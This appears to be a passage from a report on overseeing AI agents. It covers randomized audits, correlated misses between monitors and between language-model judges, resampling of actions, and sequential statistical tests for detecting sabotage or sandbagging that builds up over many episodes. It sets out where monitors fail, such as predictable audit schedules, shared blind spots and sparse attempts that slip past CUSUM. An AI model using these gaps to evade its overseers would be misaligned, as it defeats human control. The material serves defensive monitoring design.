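There are too many possible policies to compare them all, so Tong and colleagues start with a few simple ones for each side and calculate each side's best random mixture of them. One neural network then uses reinforcement learning to find the defender's best reply to the adversary's mixture, and another finds the adversary's best reply to the defender's. Each reply is added to its side's collection, and the process repeats until neither side can gain much from another policy. In their tests, this usually took fewer than 15 rounds.

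The defender always investigates any type of alert that harmless activity never sets off, and applies the random policy only to the other types.

Tong and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of data:

| | Network intrusions | Credit-card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts every half hour, on average | about 92,000 | 96 |
| Alerts the defender can investigate | 500 to 1,500 | 10 to 30 |
| Result against an adversary that adapts | 50% better than an even split between types | Usually at least 25% better than the alternatives |

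In the intrusion test, the detection software's built-in ranking of alerts did much worse than the even split. In the fraud test, Yan and colleagues' method also sometimes did worse than the even split, because it didn't allow for an adversary that adapts from one period to the next. Their method was too slow to run on the intrusion data.

The defender also has to guess how many attacks the adversary can carry out. When Tong and colleagues tested guesses that were too high or too low, the defender's losses rose by about 5% in the intrusion test and by less than 10% in the fraud test, and their method still beat the others.

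They also replaced the clever adversary with two simpler ones, one that spread its effort evenly and one that always chose the most damaging attacks. Their method still did best in the intrusion test. In the fraud test, Yan and colleagues' method did 8% to 13% better against the second adversary, but a cleverer one could make that method's results nearly 18% worse. Preparing for an adversary that adapts can therefore worsen results if the real one doesn't, though in these tests the loss was smaller than the loss from being unprepared.

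### From hospital records to AI agents

Some recent designs for overseeing AI agents already use parts of this work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler that favours the checks that detect the most for the resources they use, then randomises which of the agent's claims it checks, because a strategic agent can work around predictable audits. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for teams of AI agents, gives priority to influential agents and to those that have gone many rounds without an audit. This avoids the main fault of a fixed ranking, which can leave some agents unaudited indefinitely. However, if waiting time were the only criterion, an agent that had just been audited could expect not to be audited again for a while.

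The tests leave out attempts that raise no alert. Tong and colleagues dropped one of their eight kinds of attack because no way of ordering alerts would find it. An AI company therefore still needs some random audits of unflagged episodes, however well it chooses among its alerts.

The games may also overestimate the agent, because they assume that it knows the audit policy. An agent that starts every episode afresh may not. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) raises a similar doubt about security checks on visitors, where announcing a random policy might not matter because anybody could become a threat at any time. If the agent doesn't know the policy, a ranking is less dangerous than the games suggest. But to rely on this, a company would have to be sure that nothing about its audits appears in the documents and code the agent reads.

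An AI agent also has less choice of target than a hospital employee, who can open almost any record. Engineers decide which tasks the agent gets, so it may have to wait for a type that is rarely audited. At 2,000 tasks a day it wouldn't wait long, since a type that makes up only 1% of the work comes up 20 times a day.

Nobody knows what the agent wants, which is a harder problem. In the example with three episodes, suppose the third is worth 8 to the agent instead of 2. The mix that seemed best never audits it, so the agent gains 8, more than the 6.7 it could get if the company audited all three equally often. Spreading 30% of the audits evenly would reduce the agent's gain only to 7.2, but one audit in ten would then fall on the third episode, giving the company a chance to discover its mistake.

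A coding agent's tasks are also much harder to categorize than Vanderbilt's alerts, which are sorted by plain facts such as surnames, addresses and departments. A broad category like "changes to configuration files" could contain a few dangerous episodes among hundreds of harmless ones, and because auditors choose at random within a category, they would rarely find the dangerous ones. Narrower categories let the company target its audits better, but leave it with less data on each category and many more possible orders in which to audit them.

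Finally, the number of alerts varies from day to day. Even at Vanderbilt, alerts about neighbours averaged 114 a day with a standard deviation of 80. Caps help because a surge in one type can't use up the time meant for the others. Tong and colleagues' policy also responds to the number of alerts waiting, but it is trained on past patterns, which a new version of an AI model could change overnight. Yan and colleagues could assume that violators had almost no influence on the total number of alerts, but that assumption doesn't hold for an AI agent that does most of a company's work and so sets off most of its alerts.

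Das and colleagues offer a partial answer for audits of people's claims, where the mix of applicants may be unknown and change every round. Their algorithm tries different policies and gradually favours the ones that have done well. Over many rounds, its average result comes close to that of the best fixed policy. But the auditor has to know the payoffs in advance and see the full result of each round, including the losses from false claims that no audit found. A company overseeing an AI agent usually can't see the harm from attempts it missed.

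## Adding monitors and drawing an action again

Better auditing can't do much about attempts that the monitor doesn't flag, because only a few random audits reach them. A second monitor might flag some of what the first one misses. The company can also use *resampling*, which means drawing the agent's next action more than once and comparing or choosing among the draws. An AI model generates its output partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation may propose a harmful action on one draw and a harmless one on the next. Both methods can be weaker than they look, because two small chances multiply into a tiny one only if they are independent, and monitors' misses and repeated draws often aren't.

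### When miss rates multiply

Suppose a company runs two monitors that each miss 10% of attempts, and it flags an episode if either one raises an alert, so an attempt gets through only if both miss it. If the monitors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses, then the second monitor misses 10% of the attempts that the first one missed. Together they miss 1% of all attempts.

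If the monitors tend to miss the same attempts, the figure is higher. Their *correlation*, *r*, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss exactly the same attempts. When both have miss rate *m*, the chance that both miss an attempt is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second monitor misses 10% of all attempts but 55% of those the first one missed.

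| Miss rate of each monitor | Both miss, *r* = 0 | Both miss, *r* = 0.1 | Both miss, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |

Correlation matters more when the monitors are good. For two monitors that each miss 1%, even a correlation of 0.1 makes them both miss about 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

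A company can measure this by running both monitors on the same 1,000 synthetic attacks and counting the attacks that both miss. When each monitor misses 100, both should miss about ten of the same attacks if their misses are independent, and 55 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Like a single monitor's miss rate, the result applies only to the mix of attacks in the test.

Guessing from real alerts is riskier. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company could treat its two monitors as the two catches. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts and *r* is 0.5. Each monitor flags 900 attempts, including 855 that both flag. The biologists' formula gives a total of 900 × 900 / 855, or about 947. The monitors have flagged 945 between them, so the company would conclude that it had missed two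 attempts, when it had missed 55.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. The large company from earlier has a million episodes, ten attempts and 500 audits a day. With one monitor at the high threshold, its auditors read 40% of attempts. Adding an independent monitor with the same error rates raises the number of flagged attempts from 4 to 6.4 a day, but doubles the false alarms to about 1,000. If auditors choose alerts at random, they read only 32% of attempts. If they start with the episodes that both monitors flag, they read 40% again. To benefit from the second monitor, the company would need more audits or a better way to combine the two scores.

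### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers had similar hopes for *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program for the same job and the computer uses the majority output. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two programs will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

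Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

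The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, we would expect only about 126 such tests from their individual failure rates. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching can't fully explain them. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers remembered only one of these cases.

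One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that testing tends to remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Something similar could happen to two monitors if a company kept improving both on the same synthetic attacks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

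*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 versions passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

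Combining versions still helped. The average fell from 387 failures for a single version to 131 for a group of three that voted. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting can correct a mistake that only one member makes, but not one that two members share.

### Attempts that are hard for every monitor

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. If θ is the share of all possible programmers who would get a particular input wrong, two programmers chosen at random both get it wrong with probability θ². The chance that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the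 variance of θ. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

They illustrated this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the coins land tails together 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if they were independent.

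For monitors, θ is the chance that a monitor misses a given kind of attempt. Matching the two formulas shows what the correlation consists of:

*r* = variance of θ / [*m* × (1 − *m*)]

Suppose that attempts come in ten equally common kinds, and that each monitor misses 3% of attempts of nine kinds and 74% of attempts of the tenth. Each monitor then misses about 10% of attempts overall, and the misses of any two monitors have a correlation of about 0.5, even though they are independent within each kind. Adding a third monitor lowers the share of attempts that all of them miss from about 5.5% to 4%. If their misses were fully independent, three monitors would all miss only 0.1%. With ten monitors, about 0.5% of attempts still get past them all, and nearly all of these are of the tenth kind. An agent that happened to make only attempts of that kind would get past two monitors more than half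 the time.

Requiring a majority of monitors to agree can make this worse. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. In the example, a single monitor misses 74% of the tenth kind. A majority vote of three misses 83%, whereas acting on an alert from any of the three misses only 41%. A company might still prefer the vote because it produces fewer false alarms, but the vote would miss more of the attempts that are hardest to detect.

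### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many monitors are themselves language models, and different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

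A monitor usually has only two answers, so what matters is how often two models are wrong about the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

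*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

The formula shows that nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items may have had no clear answer, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

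Kohli also tried rewording the instructions, which left the effective number almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step, which lowered it to 1.9. A company that runs one model twice with different instructions therefore probably gets little extra protection from the second run.

People may differ from each other more than models do. Kohli estimated that a panel of human annotators was equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither result shows how often people miss the same attempts as models, but both are reasons to keep some human audits even when an AI auditor is more accurate.

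More recent models are more accurate, but their errors are no less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models (whose weights anybody can download) was only 0.07.

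This means that a weak second monitor can sometimes be more useful than a strong one. For two monitors with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the chance that both miss is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If Hossain and colleagues' error rates were miss rates, two leading models would each miss 8% of attempts, and 4.8% of attempts would get past both. Pairing a leading model with a small one that misses 34% would reduce that to 3.6%. But the small model would probably also raise far more false alarms, and judging answers is a different task from spotting attempts, so a company would have to test the pairs on its own synthetic attacks.

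A majority vote can lose a correct answer that only a few models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Someone answering a legal question can't tell which model to believe, but a company with enough auditors can investigate an alert from any of its monitors instead of waiting for a majority to agree.

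Changing what a monitor looks at may help more than changing the model behind it. One monitor could read the agent's transcript while another examines network traffic. Ideally, each would catch the attempts that the other tends to miss. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attempt. If one monitor misses 20% of the first kind and none of the second, and the other monitor does the reverse, each misses 10% of attempts overall but no attempt gets past both.

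### Drawing an action again

Suppose that at some point in its work the agent proposes a harmful action with chance *q*, and the company draws *k* actions before carrying any of them out. If the draws are independent, the chance that all of them are harmful is

*q*^*k*

Suppose the monitor scores three draws for suspicion and the company carries out the one with the lowest score. If the monitor always gives harmful draws higher scores than harmless ones, a harmful action goes ahead only when all three draws are harmful. With *q*, the chance that a draw is harmful, at 0.01, the chance of this is one in a million, compared with one in 100 for a single draw.

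If the monitor can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, drawing again doesn't reduce the risk. When each draw has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of three is harmful is about 3%, but a company that chose among the three at random would still carry out a harmful action 1% of the time. Even with a fairly good monitor, much of the theoretical gain is lost. Suppose the company draws twice, and the monitor picks the harmful action a fifth of the time when the other is harmless. The chance of carrying out a harmful action is then 0.41%. Only 0.01 percentage points of this come from cases in which both draws are harmful.

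The gain also shrinks as *q* rises:

| Chance that one draw is harmful | Chance that all three are harmful | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 10,000 times |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 times |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4 times |
| 90% | 73% | 1.2 times |

Resampling therefore works best on an agent that rarely proposes the harmful action in any given situation. An agent that persistently pursued a dangerous goal might propose the harmful action nearly every time it saw an opportunity, so drawing again would hardly help.

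An overall rate of 1% doesn't show which kind of agent the company has. Suppose that *q* is 50% in one situation out of 50 and zero in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance that three draws are all harmful is 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the chance with a steady *q* of 1%. As with Eckhardt and Lee's coins, the draws are independent within each situation, but when all situations are pooled, draws from the same situation have a correlation of about 0.5, because a harmful first draw suggests that the agent is in a dangerous situation.

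Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that repeated draws from one model are often correlated in this way. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term *self-consistent errors* for cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the reliability gained from a vote among five programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The vote achieved 44% of that gain when the programs came from different models and 24% when they all came from one. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

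Reasoning seems to make a model's mistakes rarer but more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, drawing eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But the share of problems the models usually got wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average. Harmful actions may not follow the same pattern as wrong answers, so an operator would have to measure both *q* and the correlation in realistic tests.

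### What the extra draws cost

Three draws take about three times as much computing as one, and they take longer unless the company can run them at the same time. The company can avoid most of the extra computing by drawing again only for risky actions. In OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent, 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox. Two extra draws for each of these would add about 14% to the number of draws, compared with 200% if every action were drawn three times.

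Drawing again only when the monitor flags the first draw would use even less compute, but would give up much of the protection. If the monitor misses 20% of harmful draws and *q* is 1%, a harmful action goes ahead at least 0.2% of the time, however many times the company redraws flagged actions.

The agent may also become less useful, because the same formula applies to any action that looks suspicious. Suppose the right way to fix a fault is to delete a damaged database table, and the agent proposes this in 60% of draws. If the company carries out the least suspicious of three draws, the deletion goes ahead only when the agent proposes it in all three, which happens 22% of the time. The agent may then spend hours on safer-looking repairs that don't work.

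Published tests with AI agents, including those in *Ctrl-Z*, have found that drawing an action again helped. However, *Retrying vs Resampling in AI Control* notes that earlier research paid little attention to cost and delay.

### Lower *s*, higher *c*

In the running example, *s* is 0.001, *c* is 0.01, and an agent whose series ends at the first catch has a 9.1% chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose the existing monitor misses every attempt that succeeds, and the company adds a second monitor and acts on all its genuine alerts. Each success the second monitor prevents becomes a catch, so *s* falls and *c* rises by the same amount. If both monitors miss 10% of attempts, independently of each other, the agent's chance falls to 0.9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 5%.

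For resampling, the result depends on what the company does with the draws it rejects. Suppose that in nine attempts out of ten, a harmless draw replaces the harmful one. If the company deletes the rejected draws, it also loses the chance to catch the agent through them, and *c* may fall as much as *s*. If it keeps them and monitors them as before, *c* stays the same. It might even rise if auditors examine cases in which the draws disagree. The table assumes that it triples:

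| Policy | *s* | *c* | Chance of success within 50 attempts | Eventual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| Redraw, delete rejected draws | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| Redraw, monitor rejected draws | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Redraw, audit disagreements | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Over the first 50 attempts, all three ways of redrawing work well. But if the company deletes the rejected draws, it only postpones the risk, because the average series grows from 91 attempts to 909.

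Disagreements can raise *c* by making attempts easier to recognise. A reviewer who sees only a weak piece of billing code may put it down to clumsiness. If the reviewer also sees two sound versions from the same agent, they can tell that the agent was able to write the code properly. Clumsy mistakes also vary from draw to draw, so this isn't proof, but a company can record such cases and add up the evidence over many episodes. When auditors confirm an attempt that only one monitor flagged, they have also found a weakness in the other monitor, which the company can fix before searching its old logs again.

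Harmless draws often differ too, because there are many ways to fix a bug. Auditors would soon run out of time if they had to examine every difference, so the company would need a monitor to pick out the ones that matter. Also, an agent that proposed the same harmful action on every draw would produce no differences.

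## Evidence that builds up across episodes

So far, each attempt has had the same chance, *c*, of being caught, however many came before it. But that chance can rise as the agent keeps trying, because a sign too weak to justify an audit on its own may become convincing when it recurs across episodes. How much the chance rises depends largely on which episodes the company combines evidence from.

### One look and a hundred

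Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless episodes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attempt raises the score by 0.5 on average. This is a very weak sign, since nearly a third of harmless episodes score higher than the average attempt. If the company accepts one false alarm per 1,000 harmless episodes, it must set its threshold at 3.09, and only about 0.5% of attempts score that high.

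If the company averages the scores of 100 episodes, chance variations largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the average is 0.1, and the threshold for one false alarm in 1,000 falls to 0.309. If all 100 episodes contain attempts, their average exceeds this threshold about 97% of the time, whereas checking them one by one would give a 38% chance of any alarm. If all 100 were harmless, checking them one by one would give a 9.5% chance of a false alarm.

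The advantage disappears if the 100 attempts are scattered among 10,000 episodes and the company averages all of them. The attempts then raise the average by 0.005, half its standard deviation of 0.01. The chance of an alarm falls back to about 0.5%, the same as from checking a single attempt.

In general, if *k* of the *n* episodes in a pool contain attempts, and each attempt raises the score by *d*, the average rises by

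*k* × *d* / √*n*

of its own standard deviations. For 100 attempts that each raise the score by 0.5, this gives:

| Episodes in the pool | Rise in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 97% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

### How narrowly to pool

A company should therefore pool episodes in which attempts are likely to occur together, such as those from one project or one type of task. For diffuse sandbagging on safety research, the natural choice is to pool the safety research episodes.

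Splitting episodes into narrow pools creates more chances for a false alarm. If the company splits 10,000 episodes into 100 pools of 100, it must lower each pool's false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 to keep the overall rate near one in 1,000. A pool full of attempts then raises an alarm 77% of the time instead of 97%, which is still far better than the 0.5% from averaging all 10,000 episodes together. The company can also try several groupings at once, by project, by task and by file. If that produces 1,000 pools, a pool full of attempts still raises an alarm about 60% of the time.

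Averaging suits frequent, weak attempts. An episode that scores six standard deviations above normal is easy to spot on its own but barely changes an average over 10,000 episodes. Rare, weak attempts are hard to find whether episodes are averaged or checked one at a time. The invented software company has about 50 attempts a year among half a million episodes. Even if it could pool exactly those 50, it would have only a 67% chance of an alarm after a year.

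An alarm from a pool of episodes also doesn't show which ones caused it. If a quarter of the episodes contain attempts, auditors who check ten at random have a 94% chance of including at least one attempt. They still have to recognise it, which may be difficult if it looked nearly normal to the monitor.

### Wald's test: stopping when the evidence is clear

A company that always waits for 100 episodes wastes time when the first 40 already make the answer clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for quality control in factories, where inspectors had the same problem. The test compares two explanations, here that every episode in the pool is harmless or that every one contains an attempt. After each episode, it adds the logarithm of how many times likelier the new score is under the second explanation than under the first. In the example, that amount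 is

0.5 × score − 0.125

Scores above 0.25 raise the total and scores below it lower the total. Three episodes that score 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9 contribute 0.475, −0.275 and 0.325. The total of 0.525 means that these scores are about 1.7 times as likely if the episodes contain attempts as if they contain none.

The company raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, clears the pool if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next episode. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, Wald's limits are

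log[(1 − β)/α] and log[β/(1 − α)]

With α at 0.1% and β at 3%, the limits are about 6.9 and −3.5. Wald's approximation gives an average test length of 53 episodes if all of them contain attempts and 28 if none do. A fixed-length test needs about 100 episodes for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with these error rates needs fewer observations on average.

However, the test assumes that the agent behaves the same way throughout. It would usually clear an agent that did honest work for the first 50 episodes and then sabotaged the rest.

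### Page's test: watching for a change

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for processes that may go wrong at an unknown time. The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, adds the same amounts as Wald's but never lets the total fall below zero, so honest work earns the agent no credit to use up later. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the test to find the point where a model becomes confident in its reasoning, gives the rule as

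new total = max(0, old total + latest evidence)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. A standard approximation gives these averages for the example:

| Limit | Harmless episodes until a false alarm | Episodes until an alarm if all contain attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 21 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 37 |
| 7 | 16,000 | 53 |
| 9 | 116,000 | 69 |

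Raising the limit by 2 makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer and adds only about 16 episodes to the delay. At 2,000 episodes a day, a limit of 7 would produce a false alarm about every eight days, and a limit of 9 about every two months.

These delays get much longer if only some episodes contain attempts. When fewer than half do, the total tends to drift towards zero even though the agent is misbehaving. If one episode in ten contains an attempt and the limit is 7, an alarm takes about 5,000 episodes, during which the agent makes about 500 attempts. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that analyses of badly tuned versions of the test usually assume that the total still drifts upwards after the change. Tuning the test to the smaller average rise would cut the delay to about 1,800 episodes without increasing false alarms. A company that doesn't know how common attempts are could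 run several differently tuned versions side by side.

In a simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), the accumulated record revealed a change in behaviour that checking each action missed. The simulated agent at first chose safe tools 75% of the time, borderline ones 20% and risky ones 5%. Over the next 200 steps, these shares shifted gradually to 15%, 75% and 10%. The agent never used a forbidden tool, so a rule that checked each action never triggered. A measure that compared the agent's behaviour with its first 50 steps raised an alarm about 126 steps into the drift, on average over six runs. This was an easy test, because a simple program stood in for the language model and no harmless changes occurred alongside the drift.

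### Tests that allow constant checking

People who run a monitoring system want to check the results every day. With an ordinary test of an average, each extra check is another chance of a false alarm, and someone who keeps checking will eventually get one. Recent statistical work avoids this with *e-processes*, which stay valid however often people check and whenever they stop.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains the idea in terms of betting. Someone starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly against the claim that all the episodes are harmless, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, they can't expect to make money, and the chance that they ever reach 1,000 dollars is at most one in 1,000. So if they do reach 1,000 dollars, the company has good reason to doubt the claim. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same rule to language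 model evaluations, rejecting a claim once the evidence against it reaches 1/α.

In the example with bell-curve scores, the best bet amounts to Wald's test without its lower limit. If every episode contains an attempt, the wealth reaches 1,000 after about 55 episodes on average. But if the agent first does 1,000 episodes of honest work, the bettor loses so much that winning it back takes about 1,000 episodes of attempts. *E-detectors* (2022) addresses this with tests for a change at an unknown time, like Page's, but without assuming bell-curve scores. As *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains, these methods combine many e-processes, each testing for a change at a different time, and can also mix settings when the size of the change is unknown. They control the average time between false alarms but not the chance of ever having one.

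*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test that stays valid even if auditors choose the next cases, and the subgroups to compare, as results come in. This is especially useful for a company that doesn't know which episodes to pool.

Researchers have begun to use such tests on AI agents. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with another model's score for each step of an agent's work. It uses past runs to estimate how much more often a sequence of scores like this one appears in failed runs than in successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio is high enough. Across six datasets and three agents, this method controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than the alternatives the researchers tried. It needs a lot of labelled data. To be 95% confident that at most one successful run in 1,000 will set off an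 alarm, a company would need about 3,000 successful runs to set the threshold.

A plain threshold on the latest score may do almost as well as e-valuator. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The threshold was competitive overall and raised alarms earlier. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The monitors detected nearly all harmful outputs with a scoring model trained for the task, but less than 80% with a general safety classifier. Both studies added up evidence within one run, whereas detecting weak sabotage across many tasks would require carrying evidence from one run to the next.

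### Judging a block of work by its total

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. An employer who sees only whether each task succeeds can't tell laziness from bad luck. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) addresses this with a *review strategy*. The employer pays a steady wage for a block of periods and then counts the successes. If the total is at least the expected number minus a margin for bad luck, a new block begins. If it falls short, both sides go back to a worse short-term arrangement for a while before starting a new block.

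Suppose an honest worker succeeds at 90% of tasks. In a block of 100, the expected total is 90 with a standard deviation of 3, so a margin of three standard deviations sets the quota at 81. In a block of 10,000, the standard deviation is 30 and the quota is 8,910. The margin shrinks from 9% of the block to 0.9% because luck evens out over a longer block. Radner lets the margin grow slightly faster than the standard deviation, so the chance of punishing an honest worker falls towards zero as blocks get longer.

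A worker who keeps count can exploit the margin. Radner points out that workers have no reason to make an effort for the rest of the block once they have met the quota or fallen too far behind to reach it. In the example, a worker who is honest from the start would meet the quota after about 90 tasks out of 100, or 9,900 out of 10,000, so longer blocks reduce the share of tasks on which the worker can then slack off from 10% to 1%. Longer blocks also delay any response, but the invented company completes 10,000 episodes in five working days, which few employers could match.

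Radner suggests rewarding successes beyond the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls. Another possible remedy is to hide the running total. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that private performance records make more outcomes possible. Under certain conditions, however, the gain is small, because the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate as with public records as the parties become more patient.

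The method deters poor work only if the worker is patient enough to give up an easy day now to avoid a penalty after the review. An AI agent may not care about the penalty at all. The company can still use the totals to detect poor work, but it can't assume that the reviews will prevent it.

### Inspecting more often after a catch

Environmental regulators face a puzzle. Many firms obey the rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which a firm's past record determines how often inspectors visit. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory with these figures:

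| | Ordinary group | Watch group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a detected violation | 50 | 300 |
| Result if an inspector finds a violation | Move to the watch group | Stay |
| Result if an inspector finds compliance | Stay | 90% chance of returning to the ordinary group |

Suppose obeying the rules costs a firm 200 per period. In the watch group, the expected fine for a violation is only 150, so a firm that thought only one period ahead would violate. But a firm that complies there has a 45% chance each period of returning to the ordinary group, where the expected fine is just 10. Suppose also that the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each period. A firm that starts in the watch group, complies whenever it is there, and violates whenever it is in the ordinary group expects to pay about 877 in total, compared with 1,500 if it always violates.

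Economists call this effect *leverage*. With these figures, firms in the watch group would comply at a cost of up to 352 per period. That is more than the largest fine, so a regulator who ignored past records couldn't get firms to comply at that cost even by inspecting all of them every period.

Leverage also lets a regulator get more compliance from a small number of inspections. Suppose the game continues with probability 99%, and inspectors visit 5% of the ordinary group and 20% of the watch group. The fine is zero in the ordinary group and 300 in the watch group, and a firm found complying in the watch group has a 75% chance of release. Each firm with compliance costs of 200 then spends a quarter of its time in the watch group and complies while it is there. With 100 such firms, about nine inspections per period keep 25 firms in compliance. Without leverage, the regulator would have to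 inspect those 25 firms two-thirds of the time, which takes about 17 inspections per period.

The same firms break the rules whenever they are in the ordinary group, which is three-quarters of the time. That may be acceptable for minor pollution, but it would be disastrous for a harm that a single successful attempt can cause.

The 114 students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment responded to the incentives less sharply than the model predicts. With compliance costs of 200 and a 90% chance of release, the model predicts 0% compliance in the ordinary group and 100% in the watch group. The actual rates were 11% and 63%. Cason and Gangadharan also cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that firms caught violating faced more frequent inspections for the next three to six months.

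Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that firms are identical and their compliance costs are known. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Another version of the model puts habitual offenders in a third group that they can never leave. If inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect every firm in every period.

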